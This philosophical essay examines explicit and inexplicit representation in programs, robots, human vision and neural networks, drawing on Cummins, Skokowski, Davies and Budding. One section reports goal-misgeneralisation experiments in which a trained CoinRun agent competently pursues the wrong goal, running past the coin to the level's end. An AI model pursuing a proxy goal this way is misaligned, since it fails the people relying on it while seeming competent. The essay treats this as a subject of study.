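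When the program is interpreted, the interpreter copies the line about the queen into its working memory and splits it into parts. It evaluates the condition, perhaps by comparing a counter of moves with the number 10. If the counter is lower, it starts the routine that chooses a queen move. During this process the machine contains an item that meets Dennett's definition of explicit representation, including the requirement that a mechanism reads it. The item also causes the behaviour, since CHESS would stop bringing its queen out early if someone deleted the line. Skokowski is therefore right about the computer as a whole, which contains a token of the rule.

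Cummins's claim is about CHESS, though, and it still holds if CHESS and the interpreter are two systems. There are good reasons to think they are. The same interpreter could run a program for filling in tax forms, and the same chess program could run under a different interpreter and play the same moves. They also differ in what they can do with the rule. None of CHESS's operations, such as comparing positions or scoring moves, takes the rule as input. If CHESS lost a hundred games because of how it played its queen, it could not use the text of the rule to work out what had gone wrong, even though that text would still be in the interpreter's memory.

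The interpreter's reading of the line is CHESS's execution of the rule, so a sceptic can object that distinguishing the two counts one thing twice. But it does not follow that CHESS has access to everything the interpreter does. A stock-checking routine in a warehouse can't look at the instructions a clerk reads out elsewhere in the building, even though the clerk may be part of how the warehouse works.

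Cummins could also question whether what the interpreter reads has the same content as the rule. This is clearest when a programmer compiles the program instead, translating it in advance into the processor's own instructions. The line about the queen might then become instructions to compare the number at address 2040 with 10, skip ahead if it is not lower, and otherwise start the routine at address 5120. The processor reads these instructions one after another, so they are tokens that a mechanism uses. But for the processor they are about addresses and numbers, and nothing in it indicates that address 2040 holds a count of chess moves. Even the interpreter treats the word QUEEN only as a label. If the programmer replaced it with BANANA throughout the file, the program would play exactly as before.

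This point creates a difficulty for Cummins, because a chess position is also just numbers to the processor. To say that CHESS represents the position, he must count the content that tokens have for CHESS as well as the content they have for the processor. He can do so because CHESS uses the position in many ways that make sense only if the numbers stand for pieces on a board. CHESS does not use the line about the queen in any such way.

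Suppose engineers build the program as a circuit. One part counts moves and puts a voltage on a wire while the count is below 10. The wire runs to the part that selects queen moves, and the voltage switches that part on. The voltage represents that it is early in the game, and a voltage further along may represent the command to move the queen now. No item in the circuit means "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", because the rule consists in how the two parts are connected. The circuit has no interpreter, so nothing in it reads the rule. Skokowski could still insist that the connection itself is an explicit representation, but he would then have to give up the requirement that something reads it. It would also be hard to explain why the molecules of a rubber band do not explicitly represent IF PULLED THEN STRETCH.

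The four arrangements compare as follows:

| Where the rule is | Token of it while CHESS plays | What reads the token | Can CHESS reason about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS's own data base | yes | CHESS | yes, if it has procedures for doing so |
| program file, interpreted | yes | the interpreter | no |
| compiled program | only instructions about addresses and numbers | the processor | no |
| circuit | none | nothing | no |

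The last three versions of CHESS could play identical games. On Skokowski's view, at least one of them explicitly represents the rule and the circuit does not, but this difference would not explain how they play. They play as they do because they all execute the rule. This favours Cummins, though his line between two systems may not always be easy to draw. For example, a program can be written to open its own file. If CHESS did this and rewrote a line after a run of defeats, the file would be a data base for CHESS as well as for the interpreter.

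Skokowski also concludes that the Chinese Room cannot rescue inexplicit information. In Searle's thought experiment, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English, which he can carry out, for matching one batch to another. Like the interpreter, he reads the rules, so they are explicit for him. Some critics answered Searle with the "systems reply", that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle thought it ridiculous that adding bits of paper to a man could produce understanding. He also objected that even his stomach processes information at some level of description, so the reply would imply that minds are everywhere.

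Cummins's claim is weaker than the systems reply. It requires only that the rules available to the interpreter are not available to CHESS, not that CHESS understands chess. But Searle's stomach example shows how easy it is to describe something as a second system. The case for treating CHESS as a system is that it builds representations of the board and uses them to choose moves, while a stomach does nothing comparable with its contents.

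Skokowski's objection does not extend to everything that lacks an explicit representation. Two years later, in *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates* (1996), he argued that the weights of a trained neural network carry implicit content. Because he relies on Dretske's account of information, he has to show that a certain type of training causes weights of a certain type and that such weights do not occur without it. For the second claim, he argues that an untrained network is very unlikely to have such weights. He concludes that the weights carry information about the type of events that produced them. According to his later paper *Structural Content*, this content helps to explain behaviour although agents do not explicitly use it in practical reasoning. This is close to what Cummins says of executed rules, except that the content comes from a learning history instead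 of a programmer.

Skokowski seems to need the point about content in order to hold both views. When an ordinary computer runs a neural network, the weights are numbers in its memory, and a routine reads each one and multiplies by it. If being read during implementation were enough to make content explicit, the content of the weights would be explicit too. His most natural reply is that the routine reads only "multiply by 0.37", which is not the content he attributes to the weights as a whole. Cummins can say the same about the processor that runs a compiled CHESS.

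### Procedures, declarations and the word "representation"

In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers argued over whether to give a machine knowledge as procedures for applying it or as declarative statements that a general reasoning program could use. On the procedural side, Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, held that intelligence rests on using large amounts of diverse knowledge in procedural ways, rather than on a few general principles. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, thought that factual and procedural knowledge had to be more closely connected to explain the power and speed of common-sense thought.

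Cummins says that the controversy "died for want of an issue", because everyone decided that the choice depended on what was convenient for the programmer. By his account, McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, told the field never to talk about it again. Cummins reopens it because he thinks it confused two different changes. Replacing (B) with (R) in a system's memory exchanges one piece of knowledge for another, but if the designer turns (R) into an instruction, the system no longer knows (R), however well it repairs toasters. So a system can have an expert's skill without knowing what experts typically know, whichever arrangement the designer finds more convenient.

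He goes further, claiming that the most basic explanations in cognitive science appeal to executed rules. In his view, a system's knowledge can affect its behaviour only through the instructions it executes, and it has representations only because it executes instructions that create them. A regress argument supports him. Suppose a designer moves every rule of CHESS into its data base. The program must still find the rule that fits the situation and act on it, which amounts to executing another rule: if the condition of a stored rule holds, carry out its action. Storing that rule as well would require yet another, so at some point the system must execute a rule that it does not look up.

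This shows that every system of this kind needs executed rules, but not that those rules explain most of what the system does. The designer could reduce the instructions to that single rule about carrying out stored rules and put everything about chess in the data base. A copy with a data base about appliances would repair toasters. Both systems would execute the same instruction, so only what they represent would explain why one plays chess and the other repairs toasters. The regress also doesn't show what the unrepresented rules are about, and they might only concern how to look things up.

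One commentator on Dennett, writing from the standpoint of computer science, calls program rules "procedural representations" of procedures. On this view, a program's declarative knowledge is in its data base and its procedural knowledge is in its rules. The rules are explicit to the programmer, but the program does not know, explicitly or implicitly, the procedures they represent, because the rules are not in the data base and do not follow from anything there. The commentator also says that plans in a data base do nothing until rules carry them out. Cummins makes the same point about instructions.

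Much of the disagreement here is verbal. Cummins says that CHESS does not represent its rule, and the commentator says that the rule is a representation that CHESS does not know, but both would expect CHESS to act on the rule and not to reason from it or revise it. Skokowski's disagreement with Cummins is less verbal. It is about whether being read by one part of a machine is enough to make a token belong to the system that the machine implements, and the answer affects which systems we should expect to be able to revise their own rules.

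The commentator does add one substantive condition. If the rules did not appear as more or less separate components at some level of the implementation, the machine might conform to them but would not represent them. Cummins locates the information in whatever physical structure underlies the execution of the program, without requiring a separate component for each rule. This difference hardly matters for a program, since its text settles which rules it has. But many different rules may fit the behaviour of a system that nobody programmed. A machine that brings its queen out in the first ten moves might be following a rule about the number of moves, or one about how many pieces are still on their starting squares. Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge requires something inside the machine to correspond to one rule and not the other. Without that, it is unclear what would make it true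 that the machine executes the first rule.

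## Experiments that change the surroundings

Neither a cricket nor a trained neural network has program text that settles which rules it executes, but researchers can change its surroundings and watch what it does. If the system succeeds only because of some regularity in its environment, and does not represent that regularity, then it should make a specific mistake when the regularity breaks, and its behaviour should show no sign that it has detected the change.

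When a new street opens on the route to Cummins's house, a visitor following his directions still counts crossings accurately but stops at the wrong house. Anyone with the directions and an up-to-date map can predict which one. The visitor also does not slow down at the new crossing, as someone might who expected a particular street plan and saw that it had changed. A visitor who fainted on the way would also fail to arrive, but that would tell us nothing about the directions. An informative experiment therefore leaves the system's other abilities intact and produces a specific error that we can predict.

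### A cricket that turns away from a tone

Clark based his account of how a female cricket finds a singing male on the research of Barbara Webb, who tested her ideas by building robots. In *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots*, Webb and Harrison describe a small wheeled robot with two microphones 18 millimetres apart. (Phonotaxis is movement towards a sound.) Each ear combines the sound at its own microphone with the sound at the other, delayed by a quarter of a cycle. The two signals reinforce or cancel each other depending on where the sound comes from, so the ears respond with different strengths. The method works best at 4.7 kilohertz, roughly the pitch of a real cricket's song.

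Only four artificial neurons connect the ears to the wheels. Each ear drives an auditory neuron, which excites the motor neuron on its own side and weakens the connection on the other side. A stronger signal makes an auditory neuron fire sooner, so the side that fires first controls the turn. The connections also weaken with use, so only the start of each burst of sound has much effect, and they need a gap to recover. A motor neuron fires only after several bursts in close succession. A very rapid song leaves the connections too little time to recover, while the effect of each burst in a slow song fades before the next one arrives.

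Webb and Harrison played bursts of sound to the robot at nine intervals, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot followed the sound only at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, and most closely between 34 and 50. Real crickets have a very similar preference. The robot has no separate part that recognises the song, and it just fails to turn towards sounds with the wrong rhythm.

The mechanism relies on the singer usually being a male cricket and on his being on the side that responds first. An experimenter can break the second regularity by playing the song from directly overhead, where it gives no clue to direction. Crickets still walk and turn as if tracking something. So did the robot, which meandered in no consistent direction because slight differences between its two circuits decided each turn. When the experimenters added a continuous tone from one side, the robot turned until it was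 heading directly away from the tone. Crickets also turn away from it. No male is on the side away from the tone, but the song's rhythm is clearer there, and only a clear rhythm makes a motor neuron fire.

Biologists had found the crickets' response to the tone before Webb built her robot. To explain it, they proposed that the cricket filters the sound on each side for the pattern of the song and then compares the results. The robot makes the same mistake without a separate filter or comparison. So the mistake shows that crickets depend on a clear rhythm to find the right side, but neither it nor the robot shows which mechanism inside them is responsible. Webb and Harrison modelled the robot's auditory neurons on a pair that biologists had identified in crickets, but a cricket has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the robot, and some of them could represent things that the robot does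 not.

When the whole visual scene rotates, many animals turn to compensate. This reflex helps keep them on course because a rotating scene usually means that something has pushed them off it. Webb and Harrison added the reflex to a later version of the robot, but the robot's own turns towards the sound broke this regularity by making the scene rotate, so the reflex cancelled them. Webb and Harrison fixed this by having each turn towards the sound briefly switch the reflex off. The robot then reached the loudspeaker every time, whereas without the reflex it had failed twice in 22 attempts. The added connection does not represent the difference between being pushed and turning deliberately, but it makes the reflex operate only when a rotating scene is likely to mean that the robot has been pushed.

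### Brooks's robots and the empty can

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks made reliance on the surroundings a design principle. Earlier robots typically built an internal model of the room, reasoned about it and then acted. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and complete, and that a robot need only sense it often enough. He built his robots from layers that each connect sensors to motors, with no central store of facts.

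His robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The modules that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. One used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed.

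Herbert therefore relied on two regularities: it stops when there is a can in front of it, and whatever comes between its fingers is a can. Brooks reports that when somebody handed the robot a can, the hand closed and the arm retracted, just as if the robot had found the can itself. He considers this an advantage, because a robot with no internal expectations can use an unexpected opportunity. But the same design implies that Herbert would take a pencil held between its fingers, and that its arm would start to search an empty floor if someone held its wheels still.

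Brooks writes that audiences often told him his robot would do the wrong thing if they changed its environment. He calls the habit of testing systems on obscure cases "puzzlitis". He argues that such cases seldom arise in practice, and that a robot that could handle them would be more complex and so less robust. This is a good reply for an engineer who wants a robot that works in offices. But the unlikely cases are useful to someone who wants to know what the robot's success depends on, because the regularity it relies on fails in them.

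At least one of Brooks's robots had representations. Toto, which found its way around a building, assigned a small group of processes to each landmark it met, such as a wall or a corridor, and linked the groups that stood for neighbouring landmarks. When the robot was at a landmark, the corresponding group became more active. To guide the robot to a destination, activity spread through the links from the destination's group. These groups are tokens in the philosophers' sense, because they stand for places and the rest of the system uses them to steer. Brooks regarded them as active processes rather than stored data, but a process can have content too. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with one of Brooks's papers, quotes a later passage in which he objects to critics who took him to reject all representation. He says he rejected explicit goals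 and traditional models of the world, but his robots may have partial models. Toto represents which corridors adjoin, but Herbert does not represent that it stops only at cans, so we have to ask of each regularity whether the robot represents it.

### Light from above

People also rely on regularities in this way. A bump lit from above is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, and so is a dip lit from below. We cannot tell which we are seeing from the shading alone, and we usually see the bump, as if the light came from overhead. Mazzilli and Schofield, in *A cue-free method to probe human lighting biases*, print a photograph of a real dip lit from below, which looks like a bump. We should expect this specific mistake if vision relies on overhead light.

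Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, asked whether experience could change this assumption. A prior is what a system takes to be likely before it gets current evidence. Their conference abstract, *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004), describes the method. Observers looked with one eye at shaded disks in various orientations and judged whether each was a bump or a dip, which showed where they assumed the light was. Then they could also touch the disks through a device that made each one feel like a bump or a dip. The experimenters chose the shapes to fit a light 30° to one side of the direction the observer had originally assumed. Afterwards, when the observers judged the disks by sight alone, the light direction they assumed had shifted towards the new one.

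To see what such a shift does, let *θ* be the direction of a disk's bright edge, and let *p*(*θ*) be how strongly the observer favours light from that direction. If the disk is a bump, the light comes from *θ*. If it is a dip, the light comes from the opposite side. If we leave aside any general preference for seeing bumps, the odds that the observer sees a bump are

*p*(*θ*) / *p*(*θ* + 180°) = exp(2*κ* cos(*θ* − *μ*))

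Here *p* is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, *μ* is its centre and *κ* is how sharply it peaks. In one example, *κ* is 1 and a disk's bright edge is 105° clockwise from the top, slightly below the horizontal. If the observer assumes light from directly above (*μ* = 0°), the chance of seeing a bump is about 37%. If training moves *μ* to 30°, the chance rises to about 63%, so the observer now usually sees a bump instead of a dip.

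In a follow-up, *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) used 24 disk orientations, 15° apart, and estimated each observer's assumption from 192 judgements. A shift of 30° changes the correct answer for only four of the 24 orientations. Each training block showed each of those four orientations eight times and each of the other 20 four times, for 112 trials. Eleven observers trained by touch. Their assumption had shifted significantly by the first day, in a three-hour session, and the shift persisted during the week after training, although they had presumably spent that week in ordinary light.

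A second group of eleven had the same touch training but saw the disks with both eyes, so they could see the true shapes from the start of each trial. They had more information but learned much less, with no significant shift on the first day. Adams and her colleagues suspected that learning depends on first seeing a shape wrongly and then correcting it, which they call the "oops" factor. They tested this on ten more observers, who touched nothing and saw the depth of each disk only at the moments when a hand would have touched it. These observers learned as much as the first group.

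*Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* (2011) found, by contrast, that the effects of touch on vision disappeared quickly, and its authors doubt that their observers had changed any underlying assumption. The study was about how people judge slant and distance from surface texture, so it bears only indirectly on the assumption about light.

### Can an unrepresented assumption be revised?

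These experiments seem to count against calling the assumption inexplicit. If experience can correct it, the visual system seems to be checking it against evidence, which Cummins regards as a mark of belief.

The philosopher Nico Orlandi, in *The Innocent Eye* (2014), argues that the visual system does not represent such assumptions. On this view, the visual system responds to a disk with a bright top as a bump because of its wiring, not because it draws conclusions from premises about light. It is wired this way because it developed in a world where light mostly comes from above. No state of the system means "light comes from above", though we can describe the result as an assumption.

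The formula above does not refute Orlandi. It contains a term for the observer's assumption about light, and a model of this kind fitted the observers' answers well in the 2010 study. But wiring that simply responded more strongly to some orientations than to others could produce the same answers, so the good fit does not show that anything in the brain corresponds to the term.

The "oops" experiments indicate what the learning process works on. An observer sees a disk as a dip, touches it and finds a bump. The observer explicitly represents both of these conflicting judgments about the disk's *shape*. A process that adjusts the wiring whenever such judgments conflict would shift the assumed light without needing any token about light. Neural network training works this way, since it changes the weights in response to errors in the output. So I think an assumption can respond to experience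 and still be inexplicit. To show that the system represents the assumption, we would need evidence that it uses the assumption itself in more than one way.

There is some evidence of that, but it conflicts. In 2004, Adams and her colleagues found that touch training on bumps and dips also changed people's judgements of how light or dark a different kind of figure, a folded card, was. We should expect this if judgements of shape and lightness draw on one stored direction of light. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, however, similar training changed people's judgements of shape but not the light assumption in a visual search task, in which people look for one odd item among many. The 2021 paper *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, as its title indicates, favours separate processes for the two judgements.

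People can also learn different assumptions for different settings. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, observers learned over a few hours that green light came from a direction shifted by 10° but that red light still came from roughly overhead. The assumption is therefore not a single fixed bias, but it may still not be represented, because wiring can also make a response depend on another feature of the scene, such as its colour.

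### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers who train an agent can change its surroundings during training as well as afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward.

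In the game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently but generally went past the coin to the end of the level. This is the specific mistake we would expect if the agent's behavior depended on the coin always being at the right-hand end.

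The agent did not seek out the coin, but its score could easily hide this, because an agent that runs to the right often hits a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the difference of 3.63 percentage points plausibly came only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

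Langosco and colleagues then varied the training. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents did much better at reaching coins in unfamiliar places, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different group, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere at test time. These results are stronger evidence than the mistake alone, because they show that the coin's fixed position in training caused it. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right-hand corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could be, the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

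Moving the coin does not show whether the agent relies on "go right" or "go to the wall", since both lead it past the coin. So the experimenters made the wall at the end permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports "go right".

The agent also had a "critic", which estimated how much reward was to come. These estimates guided the training of the part that chose the actions. The critic gave its highest estimates when the figure was just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. The two parts had therefore come to depend on different regularities in the same levels, with the part that chose the actions depending on the direction and the critic on the wall.

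In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

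### The same mistake with a map

These experiments are good evidence that a system depends on a regularity, but they cannot show that nothing inside it represents the regularity. A second visitor to Cummins's house might have the address and an out-of-date map, and count the crossings on the map. He would stop at the same wrong house as the visitor with the directions, although he has an explicit, but false, representation of the street plan.

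Something similar could be true of the CoinRun agent. The critic's output is a token that means roughly "a lot of reward is near", and the training process uses it. Near a wall with no coin, this representation is false. We don't need to assume that the critic also represents *why* reward is near, but the experiments don't rule it out. An activation in either part of the agent could mean that the coin is at the far right.

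The absence of any sign that the agent registers the change is weaker evidence than it seems. The agents in these experiments were feedforward networks, which compute each action from the current screen and keep no memory of earlier ones. Their weights also stayed fixed during the tests. So whatever such an agent represented, it would behave no differently in its hundredth changed level than in its first.

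The two visitors do differ if someone asks them to go somewhere else. The one with the map can work out a route to the bus depot, though that route may be wrong at the new street. The one with the directions has nothing to work from. A corresponding test for the CoinRun agent would have to give it a different task in which the usual location of coins mattered, and check whether it learned that task faster than an agent that had never been exposed to that regularity.

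## Philosophical tests for knowledge in network weights

Training changes only an agent's weights, so whatever the CoinRun agent learned about coins must be in them. The psychologist David Rumelhart based a general claim on this feature of neural networks, which he and his colleagues used as models of the mind. He wrote in *The Architecture of Mind* (1989) that in such models "almost all knowledge is implicit in the structure of the device" rather than explicit in the states (activations) of its units.

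Rumelhart and his colleagues worked on the assumption that activations can store things only for a very short time, so anything lasting has to be in the connections between units. A conventional computer keeps facts in memory until its processor fetches them. A network has no separate processor and no unit that oversees the rest, so what it has learned can affect its behaviour only by being part of the machinery that processes its inputs.

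The claim is therefore true by design of the models Rumelhart had in mind. It is nearly true of today's language models. One exception is information in the prompt. If a user types that a meeting is on Tuesday, the model can answer questions about the meeting without any change to its weights, so its activations must be carrying that fact. But "implicit" could mean several things when applied to what a model learned in training, and Cummins's classification helps to separate them.

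### Cummins's categories in a network

The fault-diagnosis program has control-implicit information about the power supply only because it would have taken a different branch if the test had failed. A standard network has no such branches. It puts every input through the same layers in the same order, so reaching the tenth layer shows only that the first nine have finished. In many networks a unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. The machine does the same arithmetic whether or not the output is zero, so this only slightly resembles a branch. Whether a unit outputs zero is also a difference in the activations, where we would look for explicit representations anyway.

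Some networks do have forks. Many large language models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which a small routing component sends each piece of text to one or a few of several sub-networks. Suppose that a router sends all French text to one sub-network, whose weights turn *pain* into "bread". Nothing in the sub-network checks the language, because English text normally goes elsewhere. Its translations are right only if the text is French, and the route the text took gives it that information. If the router mistakenly sends it an English doctor's note, it will treat "pain" as the French word for bread. The route may not be the only source of the information, because the router had to detect French from some pattern of activations, and that pattern may travel into the sub-network with the text. An experimenter could erase the pattern just after the router had used it. If the sub-network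 still translated *pain* correctly, the information would be in the route.

Domain-implicit information is easy to find in networks. Céline Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes an image classifier, studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues, that recognised horses by a watermark found on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier did well on them and nobody noticed that it relied on the watermark. Its weights link the watermark to the answer "horse", but the watermark is a sign of a horse only in that collection, just as the directions to Cummins's house work only with the right street plan.

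Weights are most like executed rules. Cummins located the information in such a rule in the physical structure that executes it, which in a network consists mostly of weights. The computer that runs the network reads the weights, as an interpreter reads CHESS's program file, but no unit in the network does. Cummins also says that explaining behaviour by any of his kinds of inexplicit information always means appealing to executed rules. For example, the horse classifier's weights carry out the same rule about watermarks whatever collection the pictures come from.

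The comparison is limited because a network has no program text and a single weight may contribute to thousands of different outputs. We therefore need some other way to tell which rule the network executes.

### What "most" could mean

People who say that most of a network's knowledge is inexplicit may mean only that nothing the network has learned is in its activations before an input arrives. This is trivially true of any network whose training changes only the weights, so no experiment could refute it. It also doesn't distinguish networks from ordinary databases. A library catalogue on a disk is not in the processor's registers until somebody searches it, but it is still a set of explicit representations.

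A bolder claim is that the learned content never appears in the activations, even while the network is using it. To test this, researchers have to examine activations during a task. If a network answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, a pattern that means "Paris" may form several layers before the output. A correlation with Paris does not show that the network uses the pattern, so researchers have to change it and see whether the later layers behave as though the city were different. Showing that a content is absent is much harder, since a search may fail only because researchers do not know how the network encodes it. They can rule this out most convincingly in networks small enough to account for every unit.

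An activation pattern that means "Paris" is the result of applying what the network learned. The generalisation behind it, such as "questions about a country's capital call for the name of a city", may never appear as an activation pattern, just as Dennett's calculator has no token of the rules of arithmetic.

A different claim is that the network can't use the learned content as a premise, combining it with other information to reach new conclusions. Researchers can't settle this by looking at activations, because a pattern might form every time but feed only one output. They can instead test whether the network can use the content in tasks unlike those in which it learned it, by teaching it a fact in one form and then asking questions that require reasoning from it.

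Rumelhart's sentence is mainly about storage. He goes further by saying that a separate processor cannot directly access the knowledge, which suggests limits on how a network can reason with what it has learned. But he also says that the pattern of activation captures what the system is representing at any time, so he leaves open how much of the stored knowledge appears there during use. *Know How*, a philosophy paper defending a theory of practical ability, quotes Rumelhart's sentence and cites Cummins's essay beside it, as if the two made the same point. Their points overlap, but Cummins was writing about programs in which the missing token never appears.

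The word "most" also requires a way of counting. A language model can probably supply far more facts about named people and places than there are rules of English grammar, so the facts make up most of its knowledge if we count items. If we instead count how often the model relies on each item, grammar makes up most of it, because every sentence depends on grammar. Someone who found tokens for all the facts and none for the grammar could therefore report that most of the model's knowledge was explicit, or that most of it was not, depending on the method of counting.

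### Davies's middle category

The problem of telling which rule a system follows is older than the debate about networks. The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar, which guides what they say although they cannot state it. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how we could tell which grammar a speaker tacitly knew, when many sets of rules fit the same speech. Budding raises the same problem for networks. A classifier that always tells cats from dogs conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat, and may conform just as well to the rule that slit pupils do. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would distinguish the two rules, but the result would only describe the network's behaviour better, without identifying anything inside the network that explains it.

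Martin Davies answered Quine by looking for the causes of the behaviour. For Davies, tacit knowledge of a rule takes more than giving the outputs the rule requires, but less than consulting a token of the rule. A system has this knowledge when all the transitions from input to output that the rule covers have a single common cause inside the system. Jane Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, describes this for a person who tacitly knows a theory. The person has a separate element for each proposition in the theory. These elements help to produce conclusions, and the causal relations among them match the logical relations among the propositions. If a person who loses one belief also loses all the others that would depend on the same proposition, that is evidence of a common cause.

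Two tiny networks illustrate the difference. Both answer three questions about the Eiffel Tower: where it is, which city to visit to see it, and which city has it as a landmark. Each question has its own input unit, which outputs 1 when someone asks that question and 0 otherwise. In the *shared* network, all three input units feed one middle unit, which feeds the output unit PARIS. In the *separate* network, each input unit feeds a middle unit of its own, and all three middle units feed PARIS. Every weight is 1, and each unit simply passes on the sum of its inputs. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the outputs of the input units, then

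shared: PARIS = 1 × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)

separate: PARIS = 1 × *x*₁ + 1 × *x*₂ + 1 × *x*₃

These are equal for every input, so no test of the answers can tell the networks apart. Changing the weights can. An experimenter could set to zero the last connection that the first question uses, the one from a middle unit to PARIS. Alternatively, a trainer could teach each network that PARIS is the wrong answer to the first question. Rumelhart describes a common learning rule, the delta rule, for doing this:

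change in weight = *ε* × (target − actual output) × input to the connection

Here *ε* sets the speed of learning. Suppose that *ε* is 0.5, the target for PARIS is 0, and training changes only the connections into PARIS. In both networks, the weight that carries the first question falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25 and, after the third round, to 0.125. The activation of PARIS for each question is then as follows:

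| Network | Location | City to visit | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, before any change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared, one connection cut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate, one connection cut | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared, after three rounds of training | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Separate, after three rounds of training | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

The shared network meets Davies's condition for the rule that questions about the Eiffel Tower call for the answer "Paris", because its three answers have a common cause, the connection from the middle unit to PARIS. The separate network has three independent causes, like a student who has memorised three answers without noticing that they are about the same thing. In practice the contrast would be less clear, because training normally changes all the weights. Part of the change in the shared network would occur in the link from the first question to the middle unit,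 so the other two answers would fall less.

Davies's condition tests how the causes of behaviour are organised, which reliability does not reveal. According to the theory in *Know How*, a system knows how to do something only if it reliably produces the right outputs, by a process that is practicable for it and that works at least as well when its inputs are accurate as it does in general. The paper gives the example of a nineteenth-century New York doctor who was famous for predicting hepatitis by feeling patients' tongues, when he was spreading it from one patient to the next. The theory rightly implies that he did not know how to diagnose the disease. But both Eiffel Tower networks pass its test, because the difference between them does not affect how often they are right.

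The shared network also shows that Davies's condition has little to do with reasoning. The network cannot answer which tower is in Paris, because no connection leads from PARIS back to the middle unit. Budding notes that philosophers have hesitated to call tacit knowledge belief for a related reason. A person uses tacit knowledge only in specific circumstances, such as forming sentences, whereas beliefs have many uses. She sets that debate aside and uses "tacit knowledge" to mean the causal structure.

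Heal's example suggests that the condition is easy to satisfy. She imagines predicting how someone's heart will respond to three flights of stairs by experimenting on a spare heart. The spare heart's size, its layout and the resilience of its muscle each affect a whole class of predictions, just as a separate proposition in a theory of hearts would. By Davies's definition, someone who can consult the spare heart has a tacit theory of hearts. Heal was writing about whether people predict each other's thoughts by applying a theory or by using their own minds as a model, and she argues that on this definition the difference disappears. She notes that the spare heart's theory seems bound to be true, provided that other hearts are similar, and that it makes no sense to say its owner has forgotten part of the theory. A network's weights differ in both respects, because they can link the tower to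 the wrong city, and further training can erase one fact and leave the rest. They are therefore closer to ordinary tacit knowledge than the spare heart is.

### Davies's doubt and Budding's answer

Davies himself denied that neural networks of the usual kind have tacit knowledge. According to Budding, he set three conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must have meanings, which rules out the rubber band. Second, the internal causes must match the patterns in those meanings, with one cause for each rule, which Budding calls causal systematicity. Third, inputs that fall under the same rule must share some physical property that activates the common cause, as a shared shape lets one key open several locks. Davies calls this third condition syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

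Davies thought networks fail the last condition because they spread the representation of a word over many units, in a pattern that changes with context. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have nothing in common, they need not engage the same cause.

A small calculation shows where this argument is weak. Suppose that three units respond as follows:

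- "drinking coffee": 0.9, 0.1, 0.4
- "a cup of coffee": 0.5, 0.5, 0.1
- "drinking tea": 0.6, 0.1, 0.4

No unit in this layer responds identically to the two coffee phrases. But a unit in the next layer that adds the first two numbers, and becomes active only when the total is above 0.8, gets 1.0 from each coffee phrase and 0.7 from "drinking tea". It treats the coffee phrases alike because of a property they share, the total of their first two numbers. Davies could object that this total matters only because of how the next unit weighs its inputs. However, Budding uses "syntax" to mean the physical properties of an input that determine its causal consequences, and in this network the total does determine them.

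Budding instead weakens the condition. She argues that language models need no identical property, because they give words with similar meanings similar vectors, or lists of activations, and similar vectors tend to be processed in similar ways. She credits this to the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors at the start. In the example above, though, similarity gives the wrong result, because "drinking coffee" is at a distance of 0.3 from "drinking tea" and about 0.64 from "a cup of coffee", yet the next layer groups it with "a cup of coffee". The embedding layer is also an odd place to look, because in a standard language model it gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so the repeated word "coffee" would meet Davies's original condition there. Later layers produce the variation with context, along with any similarity between "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave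 Eiffel's company built".

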